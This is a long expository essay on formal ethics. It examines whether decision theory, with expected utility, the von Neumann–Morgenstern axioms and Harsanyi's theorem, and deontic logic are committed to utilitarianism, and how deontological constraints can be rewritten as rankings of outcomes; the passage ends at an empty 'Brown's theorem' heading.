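# Whether a logic of ethics can avoid utilitarianism and still capture deontological constraints

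## What would it mean for a formalism to be committed to utilitarianism?

Formal ethics applies logic and mathematics to moral reasoning. Its practitioners build formalisms to state moral views exactly and apply them to cases. A formalism is a formal language together with rules of inference, a semantics (an account of when each sentence is true) or a rule for choosing acts. Two kinds matter most for the old dispute between moralities of duty and moralities of good results. Logics of obligation have symbols for duty, permission and prohibition. Decision theory starts from a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, usually with numbers, or "utilities", attached.

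Utilitarianism combines several claims, and a formalism is not itself a moral theory, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to pair decision theory with utilitarianism, or logics of obligation with duty. The word "utility" makes the first pairing especially tempting.

### Utilitarianism in three parts

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. It does not specify what makes one outcome better than another. Utilitarianism, whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, adds that one outcome is better than another when the sum of everyone's welfare is greater.

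*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) divides utilitarianism into three parts: consequentialism (judge acts by the states of affairs they lead to), welfarism (judge states of affairs only by people's welfare) and sum-ranking (judge welfare by adding it up). In the earlier *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) set out to criticise only the features of utilitarianism that do not come from consequentialism.

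Each claim discards information. In a society of *n* people, welfarism reduces everything one might know about them to *n* numbers, one for each person's welfare. Sum-ranking adds these numbers into a single total, which leaves out how welfare is distributed. Consequentialism then uses the total to assess acts, rules and institutions. As Sen and Williams point out, someone judging actions therefore doesn't need to know "who is doing what to whom", provided they know the total.

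One can hold some of these claims and reject the rest. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 5 and 6 in one outcome, and of 3 and 15 in another. Sum-ranking ranks the second outcome higher, because its total is 18 rather than 11. Someone who ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person prefers the first, where the lowest level is 5 rather than 3. Someone who ranks outcomes this way is still a consequentialist and a welfarist, and rejects only sum-ranking. Economists commonly read John Rawls's "difference principle" in this way.

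A consequentialist theory can also drop welfarism. Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory* describes a choice between giving $50 to John, to whom the giver has promised it, and giving it to Bill, who would benefit slightly more. If only welfare counts, Bill should get the money. A consequentialist who also counts promise-keeping as good can give it to John. The ranking of outcomes need not depend on welfare at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a theory on which one outcome outranks another if and only if the agent breaks none of the Ten Commandments in the first and breaks one in the second. This theory still requires people to bring about the top-ranked outcome, but it is not utilitarian.

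Rule-utilitarians reject consequentialism about acts. They can agree with Bentham that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. But they judge an act by whether it fits the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most pleasure, so breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would do slightly more good than keeping it.

Other sources divide utilitarianism differently from Sen. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists four elements, with impartiality as a separate item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates eleven claims within classic utilitarianism, most pairs of which are logically independent. One of these is agent-neutrality, the claim that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on whether the person ranking them is also the person acting. Ethical egoists, who rank outcomes by how good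 they are for the agent, reject this claim. It is easy to overlook in Sen's version and matters a good deal for what follows.

### Constraints, options and Mary's case

Deontological theories judge choices by whether they conform to moral norms. In the familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), each agent must obey the norms rather than try to maximise how often people obey them. Two features of common moral opinion show how this differs from consequentialism.

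An option is a permission to do something other than what would be best overall. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve a moderate pain, because you have built up a tolerance. Two strangers in similar pain need only one each. Giving them your painkillers would relieve twice as much pain, yet most people think you may keep the tablets.

The other is the deontological constraint, a prohibition on doing an act of some kind even when doing it would prevent more acts of that kind. A constraint departs more seriously from consequentialism than an option does, because the owner of the painkillers is still allowed to do what is best, whereas a person under a constraint is not. Constraints need not be absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view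 that averting a catastrophe can justify breaking a constraint.

In a case from Nair, Sally and Tim will each murder a different innocent person unless Mary murders a third. According to common sense, Mary should refrain, even though two people will then be murdered instead of one.

Other well-known examples are less useful as tests. In the case that philosophers call Transplant, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who are dying of organ failure. A consequentialist who has given up welfarism can condemn the surgeon quite easily, by treating a killing as far worse than a death from disease. The same move does nothing for Mary. However bad a murder is, two murders are worse than one, other things being equal. (Much of the philosophical dispute about such cases turns on whether other things *are* equal.)

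The definition refers to acts "of that kind", so a theorist could accept the verdict about Mary but deny that her murder and Sally's are of the same morally relevant kind. By the definition, the case would then involve no constraint. Nair avoids this problem by using "constraint" as a label for the cases themselves, however a theory interprets them. That seems sensible, since the verdict about Mary is what a formalism has to deliver.

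Philosophers usually explain Mary's case by saying that common-sense morality is agent-relative, meaning that it gives different agents different aims. Mary's aim is that Mary not murder, Sally's is that Sally not murder, and no single ranking of outcomes captures both. A theory could instead rank outcomes separately for each agent, but philosophers disagree about whether it would still count as consequentialism. Nair uses the word only for theories with one shared ranking, which at least keeps the disagreement about Mary clear.

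### The two families

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, if you are obligated to return a friend's car by noon, then it is impermissible for you not to return it by noon. Deontic logicians want a system that delivers such inferences. Ernst Mally made an early attempt in 1926, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) credits Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951 with turning the subject into a full branch of symbolic logic. Von Wright drew on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and many later systems also treat obligation as a sort of necessity. The analogy is limited because whatever is necessary is true, but people often violate their obligations. Nothing in the basic apparatus refers to welfare, and at first sight nothing in it refers to outcomes either.

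Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences among options should fit together, especially when the agent is unsure what will happen. If the preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them by giving higher numbers to preferred options. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox version, an agent should prefer the option with the highest average utility, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Utility in this sense measures how desirable the agent finds an option, rather than pleasure and pain as it did for Bentham, so even a person who cares only about keeping promises can have a utility function. The theory may still not be neutral between ethical views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the utilities and probabilities of an act's possible outcomes fully determine the act's rank, which looks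 a lot like consequentialism even if it has nothing to do with welfare.

### Where a commitment can sit

Neither family gives a verdict on Mary until someone supplies the norms or the ranking. The useful test of whether a formalism is committed to a moral claim is therefore whether the claim holds whatever norms or ranking a user supplies. Being convenient for utilitarians is not enough, since arithmetic is convenient for them too and is not utilitarian.

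A commitment of this sort can enter at four places.

**The vocabulary** determines what users can express. A language that records only the total welfare in each outcome cannot express the prohibition on Mary's act, because it has no terms for who murders whom. A limited vocabulary can also restrict consequentialists. In a language that has "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" but no way to express "better than", they can state their verdicts but not the reason for them.

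**The theorems** are the sentences that hold whatever norms the user supplies. In standard deontic logic, for example, it is a theorem that obligations never conflict. A person who believes in moral dilemmas, situations in which every available act is wrong, must give up either the belief or the logic. The logic is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't make it utilitarian or anti-utilitarian, since some consequentialists also accept dilemmas because they think certain values are incomparable. Heikki-Pekka Innala makes this complaint more generally, arguing that mainstream deontic logicians start from classical logic, which is neutral about subject matter, and end up with a logic tied to ethics proper.

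The truth conditions of "ought" can include a commitment that the theorems do not reveal. On one semantics, "it ought to be that Mary refrains" is true when Mary refrains in every acceptable possible world, a possible world being a complete way things might be. On another, it is true when she refrains in every one of the best worlds. Only the second relies on a ranking of worlds. Logicians have shown that both approaches yield exactly the same basic system, so a reader could not tell from the theorems alone whether the semantics used a ranking. A ranking would not by itself show that the formalism was committed to utilitarianism, because it might order worlds by how many duties people fulfil in them.

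**The rule for choosing an act** is the part of decision theory that looks most committed to utilitarianism. The standard rule is "perform the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose Mary is certain of the facts and assigns −1 to every murder, whoever commits it. Murdering scores −1 and refraining, which allows two murders by Sally and Tim, scores −2, so the rule requires her to murder. If she instead assigns −10 to a murder of her own and −1 to anyone else's, murdering scores −10 and refraining still scores −2, so the rule requires her to refrain. This prohibition is not absolute, because it fails once her murder would prevent eleven others. A different kind of rule, such as "set aside every act that is a murder and choose freely among the rest", forbids the murder, as common sense does, without ranking outcomes and regardless of how many murders Sally and Tim have planned.

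## Does using a utility function make a theory utilitarian?

Mary's utilities, −10 for a murder of her own and −1 for anyone else's, are nearly arbitrary as long as she is certain of the facts, since any numbers that ranked refraining above murdering would lead her to the same choice. Their sizes start to matter once she faces risks. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences between risky prospects. Their theorem is the standard reason for thinking that a rational agent has a utility function.

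### From preferences to numbers

A prospect gives each of several outcomes some probability. Let A ≽ B mean that the agent likes prospect A at least as much as prospect B, and A ≻ B that she strictly prefers A. Let pA + (1 − p)C be the prospect of getting A with probability p and C otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms that suffice for the theorem, together with the ordinary rules for simplifying compound lotteries:

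- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p above zero.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. Any other function that represents the preferences in this way has the form au + b, where a is positive, so it differs from u only in scale and zero point, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.

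The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If we choose 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the lower value to the higher.

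Suppose a future without murders has utility 0 for Mary, a murder by Sally has utility −1, and a murder by Mary herself has utility −10. Since 10% of −10 is −1, Mary is indifferent between a murder that Sally is certain to commit and a 10% chance of committing one herself. The tenfold difference in utility reflects how much more strongly Mary objects to being the murderer. It doesn't measure anyone's welfare, since the two victims might lose exactly as much by dying.

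Mary also doesn't have to consult these numbers when she chooses. An observer can derive them from her preferences, whatever she cares about, so the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism on its own. This doesn't settle whether the axioms are morally neutral. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, think they may not be. They argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but accommodates some other versions less easily.

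### Continuity and absolute priority

Suppose a woman gives avoiding murder absolute priority over money. She prefers gaining a pound to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to committing a murder. The continuity axiom then implies that she would accept a gamble that yields either the pound or a murder, provided the chance of murder is small enough. But because her priority is absolute, she will refuse the gamble at any probability of murder above zero. Her preferences therefore violate the axiom, and no standard utility function represents them.

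Even a very large penalty for murder doesn't help. Let gaining nothing have utility 0, the pound 1 and murder −D. A gamble with probability r of murder, and otherwise the pound, has expected utility (1 − r) − rD, which is positive whenever r is below 1/(1 + D). If D is 999,999, she accepts any risk of murder smaller than one in a million. A larger D lowers this threshold, but no finite D lowers it to zero.

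The woman can rank all prospects by the probability of murder, using expected money to break ties, and this ranking satisfies the other three axioms. So a person can rank outcomes and still violate continuity. The axiom excludes rankings in which one consideration has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of a second consideration can outweigh any amount of the first.

Several deontologists have held views of that form. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, mentions Kant's apparent view that one may never lie, even to protect others from harm, and Thomas Starkie's view that one may never deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people one would convict in the process. But consequentialists can have lexical priorities too, for example if they think that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. And a moderate deontologist with Mary's utilities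 satisfies continuity. The axiom therefore excludes absolutist views, whether or not they are consequentialist.

Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although any drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone. This suggests that they don't give even lives absolute priority when risk is involved. An absolutist about murder can reply that a fatal road accident isn't murder. The reply seems fair, but because murder is intentional, it makes "a one-in-a-trillion chance of committing murder" hard to interpret. The closest case is probably firing a gun with a trillion chambers and one bullet at someone.

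### What completeness rules out

Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of prospects or regard them as exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a doubtful case is a choice between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach sixty. If the two options were exactly equal, then the first option would become better if it made a third person literate. Someone who still can't decide after that improvement regards the options as incomparable, which violates completeness.

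The axiom also has consequences for moral dilemmas. If a ranking of finitely many acts is complete and transitive, at least one act is as good as every other, so a rule that tells agents to choose a best act always permits something. Now drop completeness, and suppose that neither of the only two available acts is at least as good as the other. If morality requires an act that is at least as good as every alternative, both acts are wrong. Smith accordingly agrees with Chad Lee-Stronach that expected utility theory, read as a moral theory, effectively precludes dilemmas. Standard deontic logic excludes them as well, but by a theorem about "ought" rather than an axiom about "better". (A more lenient rule would permit any act that no alternative beats, and then both acts would be permissible.)

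One defence of completeness makes it trivial by defining preference as choice, as some economists do. People always end up choosing something, so their preferences must be complete. But a preference defined this way is no longer a judgement about which option is better, and a moral theory needs such judgements.

Formal theorists can also give up the completeness axiom. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a set of utility functions and prefer one prospect to another only when every function in the set agrees. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work on combining the preferences of many such agents, and *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops both axioms named in its title. Someone who rejects completeness for moral reasons can therefore still use utility functions.

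### Harsanyi's theorem

Nothing so far requires an agent to care about anyone's welfare, let alone add it up. Greaves (2017) observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians did little to justify adding up welfare. Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person, but did not explain why they should sum them rather than combine them some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for summing that starts from expected utility theory.

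Harsanyi wrote about the preferences of individuals and of society. Many philosophers now follow John Broome in writing instead about what is better for each individual and what is better overall. In these terms the aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. For each individual, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that individual satisfies the four axioms.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the four axioms.
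3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out).

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, represents the overall ranking, and that every weight is positive.

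Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, each get a fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so let a banana have utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 on each person's scale. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. On the overall scale, let the outcome have value 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

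For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the Pareto principle implies that these prospects are also equally good overall. If w is the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has value 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has value 0.5v, where v is the overall value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

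The next example compares two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two tosses are therefore equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.

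Since the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, the two tosses must have equal expected value. If x is the value of the outcome with the apple and the strawberry, then ½x = ½(0.6w) + ½(0.5v), so x = 0.6w + 0.5v. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

Most of the argument's moral content is in its comparison of the two tosses. The first toss guarantees that Ann and Bob fare alike, or nearly so, and the second guarantees that one of them does much better than the other. An egalitarian might well prefer the first toss, but that preference violates the Pareto principle, because neither person can expect to do better under the first toss. Peter Diamond raised a related worry about the second premise in 1967. Suppose there is one indivisible prize, and it would be equally good overall for Ann or Bob to get it. Tossing a coin for the prize seems better than handing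 it to Ann, since the toss gives Bob a fair chance. Yet expected utility theory implies that the toss is exactly as good as either result.

### Equal weights

The proof fixes only the sum of w and v, which is 1. If w is 0.9 and v is 0.1, the weights might reflect favouritism towards Ann, or a banana might do Ann far more good than it does Bob. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, two people can have identical preferences over holidays, lotteries included, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option.

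Getting equal weights takes two more assumptions. One is that welfare can be meaningfully compared between people, and the other is impartiality, which means that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. We can choose units for Ann's and Bob's utilities that build in the weights, so that overall value is u(Ann) + u(Bob). Impartiality then implies that, for any welfare levels s and t, Ann at s and Bob at t is as good as Ann at t and Bob at s. The gap between Bob's utility and Ann's must therefore be the same at every level. This constant gap cancels out when outcomes are compared, so the same utility function can be used for both people. *Measure of Morality* (2025) likewise adds impartiality to Harsanyi's theorem as a separate condition, under which permuting the individuals does not change the social ranking.

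### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Economists often describe Harsanyi's theorem as a derivation of utilitarianism. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* says that the Pareto principle yields "a utilitarian social evaluation". Amartya Sen objected to this reading in the 1970s. In his words, the theorem yields "only linearity". Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and its premises don't imply that these are the same quantity.

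Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome Ann and Bob each have 5 units of welfare, and in another Ann has 10 and Bob has none. Total welfare is the same in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so the ranking that fits Harsanyi's theorem favours the equal outcome. This ranking satisfies all three premises and impartiality, but it is prioritarian, meaning it gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off.

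Weymark (1991) points out that Harsanyi's axioms concern only how prospects are ranked, and that many different functions can represent the same ranking. If we replace each person's utility u with eᵘ, everyone still ranks outcomes in the same order, but the same social ranking is now given by the product of the new utilities instead of the sum of the old ones. So it is hard to see what moral significance the addition could have had. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* accordingly puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when it describes the rules that Harsanyi axiomatized.

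Harsanyi replied that if society ranks policies by the sum of people's utilities, refusing to call these utilities a measure of welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't really answer Sen, but later writers have developed better replies.

Broome's reply relies on what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives that person at least as much expected welfare. If this is true, utility is just welfare on a different scale, and Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare. The square-root example violates the hypothesis, because 5 units for certain are better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or nothing, although the expected welfare is the same. Broome concedes that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, since most people would think it reasonable to be cautious with one's own welfare. He suggests that we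 have no clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another until we adopt a measure, and that we may use the hypothesis to define one.

Greaves illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose warehouse workers can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger by seeing which doorways they fit through. If one worker asks whether a box is "twice as big" as another, the question has no answer until someone specifies whether it concerns length, area or volume. Greaves argues that "welfare" was similarly indeterminate when the classical utilitarians used it. In her view, Harsanyi's procedure made the word more precise without contradicting its earlier use, and a weighted form of utilitarianism is true under the resulting meaning. She accepts that equal weights need a separate argument.

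If Greaves is right about the word, Sen can't accuse Harsanyi of confusing two well-defined quantities. But part of the utilitarian conclusion then comes from a decision about how to measure welfare, and other measures are available. One could count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or ask how many years in one condition are worth a year in another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find questionable assumptions in each of these, which helps Greaves somewhat. Anyone who still thinks that one of them captures real amounts of welfare will find Sen's objection as strong as before. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) was not persuaded by a related proposal from Broome and Mathias Risse, although he granted that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked.

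Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen without redefining welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assume this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must then represent the same ranking. If the outcomes are varied enough, one ranking can be both a sum of welfare and a weighted sum of utilities only if each person's welfare is a rescaling of that person's utility. Therefore, anyone else who satisfies the conditions also maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

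The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption about the classical utilitarian, which is false in the square-root example. The utilitarian there regards welfare levels of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) as equally good, and no weighted sum of square roots with positive weights gives all three the same value. So the assumption excludes the kind of case that worried Sen. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would want to reject the assumption, and they present their result as an answer to Sen rather than as a proof of utilitarianism.

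### Where a deontologist gets off

Mary's utilities satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but violate the Pareto principle. Suppose that either she or Tim will murder a certain man, and that everyone, including Mary and Tim, will be equally well off whichever of them does it. The principle implies that the two outcomes are equally good, but Mary's utility is −10 if she does it and −1 if Tim does. More generally, under the principle, who kills whom or whether anyone breaks a promise can affect the ranking only if it affects somebody's welfare. The aggregation theorem also uses a single overall ranking, whereas common-sense morality seems to give Mary and Sally different aims.

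A deontologist could instead accept all of Harsanyi's premises and even agree with the utilitarian about which outcomes are best. The theorem is about how good prospects are. It doesn't settle whether Mary may murder one person to bring about the better outcome, and someone who believes in constraints will say she may not. Absolutists also object because they reject continuity, and people who believe in incomparable values will reject completeness.

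Sen divides utilitarianism into welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism. Harsanyi assumes welfarism through the Pareto principle. He then proves that the overall ranking has an additive form, which is surprising because no premise mentions addition. Turning this into sum-ranking of *welfare* requires Bernoulli's hypothesis or something similar, and making the weights equal requires comparability and impartiality. The proof does not address consequentialism, the part of utilitarianism that conflicts most directly with constraints.

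## Can every deontological constraint be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes?

A deontologist who accepts Harsanyi's premises can rank outcomes just as a utilitarian does and still forbid Mary to bring about the better one. Some philosophers think this concedes too much. The deontologist could instead change the ranking so that the outcome in which Mary refrains ranks highest, and she maximizes by refraining. This is an example of consequentializing, which means finding a ranking of outcomes whose maximization gives the same verdicts as a non-consequentialist theory.

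### The procedure

Suppose that, on some theory, an act is permissible if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. For each choice an agent might face, we can rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. If some permissible acts are morally better than others on that theory, we can rank their outcomes higher too. We can then define a new theory that doesn't mention respect, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The new theory is consequentialist in form, and its verdict on every act matches the old theory's because we based the ranking on the old theory's verdicts.

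Rewriting a constraint as a ranking of outcomes requires a broad notion of an outcome. Utilitarians usually take an outcome to be what an act causes, but consequentializers include everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Breaking a promise is then part of its own outcome, and can lower that outcome's rank even if nobody is worse off.

Philosophers can also rewrite theories in non-consequentialist terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. So being able to rewrite a theory is weak evidence about what the theory is like, though it is better evidence about what a formalism built on rankings can express.

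### Three motives

Earnest consequentializers want a theory they can believe. They are drawn to the idea that it can't be wrong to do what is best, and they blame utilitarianism's bad verdicts on its crude ranking of outcomes. They must believe the new ranking too, so they don't simply copy it from a list of verdicts. They adjust rankings and verdicts against each other, and sometimes give up a verdict. Suppose a theory implies that a father does better to turn his daughter in to the police, but he seemingly ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. An earnest consequentializer must revise one of these judgements. Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that the project defeats itself. He thinks an outcome-based picture of action makes consequentialism compelling, but that picture leaves no room for a distinction between killing and letting die, and consequentializers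 bring the distinction back to save the verdicts.

Notational consequentializers draw a more deflationary conclusion. They compare a theory and its consequentialist counterpart to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and infer that the division between consequentialists and their opponents is unimportant. (Whether two theories with the same verdicts are really the same theory is a separate dispute.)

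Pragmatic consequentializers want to use the tools of decision theory. Seth Lazar, for example, ranks outcomes to extend a deontological theory to cases of uncertainty. Consequentializers with this aim can admit that the ranking doesn't explain why murder is wrong.

An earnest consequentializer can tolerate some mismatch with the original theory, whereas the other two need the verdicts to match exactly. *In Defense of Consequentializing* (Dreier 2011) defends the claim that an exact match is always possible, at least for "each plausible moral view". S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks it matters more whether we *should* consequentialize a theory than whether we can, but someone choosing a formalism first needs to know whether it can be done.

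### One ranking for everybody

Giving every murder the same large negative weight doesn't help with Mary's case, since two murders still weigh more than one. Robert Nozick called the resulting view a "utilitarianism of rights".

According to a common argument, no shared ranking could forbid Mary to murder. If the outcome in which Mary refrains is better, her one murder must be worse than Sally's and Tim's together. But then Sally's murder must be less bad than Mary's and Tim's together, so if Sally were in Mary's position, she would be permitted to murder. Since Mary is not special, the ranking must be wrong.

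Nair shows that this argument fails. The reason for ranking Mary's refraining higher might be her circumstances rather than her identity. Suppose we value "clean-handed" refraining, in which a person would refrain whatever was at stake and whether or not anyone intervened. If Mary refrains, the world contains one clean-handed refraining and two murders. If she murders, it contains one murder and two people who refrain only because she stopped them. Someone who gives enough weight to clean-handed refraining can rank the first outcome higher, and can also rank Sally's refraining higher when the roles are reversed. These values may be strange, but they yield both verdicts from one consistent ranking.

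Shared rankings run into real trouble when two people face the same pair of outcomes. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, gives a case with this structure. Leave Tim out of it, and suppose there are only two possible outcomes:

- In w₁, Mary murders someone and Sally does not.
- In w₂, Sally murders someone and Mary does not.

Each woman can choose between w₁ and w₂, and according to common sense each should refrain from murder. Mary must therefore choose w₂ and Sally must choose w₁. If w₁ is better, maximizing requires Mary to murder. If w₂ is better, it requires Sally to. If they are equally good, it permits each woman to murder. No other ranking of two outcomes is possible, so neither the clean-hands strategy nor any other theory of value can make maximizing forbid both murders.

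Giving each agent a separate ranking solves the problem. Mary still assigns −10 to a murder she commits and −1 to a murder anyone else commits, and Sally does the same in her ranking. Mary scores w₁ at −10 and w₂ at −1, so she refrains. Sally's scores are the reverse, so she refrains too.

The numbers needn't be arbitrary. Portmore (2021) holds in *Consequentializing Constraints* that an act is permissible if and only if there is no alternative whose prospect the agent ought to prefer. He thinks agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, which makes it reasonable for Mary to care more about not murdering than about whether others murder. Similarly, Dreier, as a parent, finds it fitting to prefer his own children's safety to yours, and fitting for you to prefer your children's safety to his.

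Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have tried to keep a shared ranking by giving everyone the aim of minimizing murders *committed in order to prevent other murders*, with priority over minimizing murders in general. This handles Mary's original case, because her murder would be preventive and Sally's and Tim's are not. But suppose Sally and Tim are each planning a preventive murder. If Mary stops them by murdering someone, there will be one preventive murder instead of two, so murder now serves the shared aim. The aim doesn't help with w₁ and w₂ either, since each contains one preventive murder and so they seem to rank equally.

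### Killing once now to prevent killing twice later

A ranking specific to Mary can still give the wrong result when all the murders in question are hers. Suppose that she will murder two people tomorrow unless she murders one today. If she assigns −10 to each of her murders, whenever it occurs, murdering today scores −10 and refraining scores −20, so she would have to murder today. Many deontologists would object that a constraint forbids the murder she is now considering, even if it would prevent her from committing two later.

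If Mary can refrain from murder both today and tomorrow, Portmore thinks she should, since that is her best option. If she can't, it is doubtful that tomorrow's murders are as free as today's, and so doubtful that they are morally comparable. He suspects that a clean example may be impossible to construct.

Frances Kamm's version partly avoids this difficulty by placing the agent's initial wrongdoing in the past. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over it. Most people think he may not shoot. Yet if he assigns −10 to each murder he commits, shooting scores −10 and refraining scores −50.

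One solution is to make rankings relative to times as well as agents. An agent could give −10 to a murder he would commit *by what he does now* and −1 to every other murder, including his own at other times. The bomber then gives −10 to shooting and −5 to refraining. Mary gives −10 to murdering today and −2 to the two murders tomorrow. Tomorrow she will have a new ranking that gives −10 to each of those murders.

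The same change deals with Christopher Howard's objection that agent-relative rankings are self-indulgent because they base constraints on a preference for keeping one's own hands clean. In a case Portmore discusses, you have given Valentino a slow poison, and Yasmin has given half as much to each of two other people. You have just enough antidote to save either Valentino or both of Yasmin's victims. If you score every murder of your own at −10, you must save Valentino, which does look self-indulgent. If you score only what you would do now, his death counts for −1 and the other two deaths together count for −2, so you save the two.

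Portmore reaches these verdicts differently, by arguing that the ranking should penalize treating a person as a mere means rather than having killed someone. The poisoner has already treated Valentino as a mere means and can't undo it, while the bomber would be treating a sixth person that way. Portmore also gives special weight to the present. He thinks an agent should generally prefer not to murder now, even if murdering now would reduce the number of murders she commits over her life. But she might permissibly murder one person to prevent dozens of her own future murders, or hundreds of other people's.

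Some constraints don't seem to be relative to time. Suppose Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. Most people think he should keep the two promises. But if David, not Joe, promised to help Bill and Frank, Joe shouldn't break his promise to Mark to enable David to keep his. Both verdicts follow if Joe ranks outcomes by how few promises he himself breaks.

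Time-relative rankings have a practical drawback, because an agent needs a new one at every moment. A commenter on lukeprog's forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* raised this about an absolute ban on lying. One can assign infinite disutility to lying now, but the next moment requires another function. A function that already gave infinite weight to the later lie might permit lying now to prevent it. Another commenter proposed a single function that assigns negative infinity to any history containing a lie. This works as long as the agent can avoid lying altogether. If every available history contains a lie, they all get the same score, and the function rules none of them out.

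A fixed ranking with finite weights does somewhat better, because nobody can change the past. Suppose Mary's murders count for −100 on Monday, −10 on Tuesday and −1 on Wednesday. On Monday she won't commit one murder to prevent two on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she won't commit one to prevent two on Wednesday. Oddly, though, a murder on Monday becomes permissible if it prevents more than ten on Tuesday, yet it would have to prevent at least a hundred on Wednesday. Rankings that change over time can keep the threshold the same.

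### Brown's theorem

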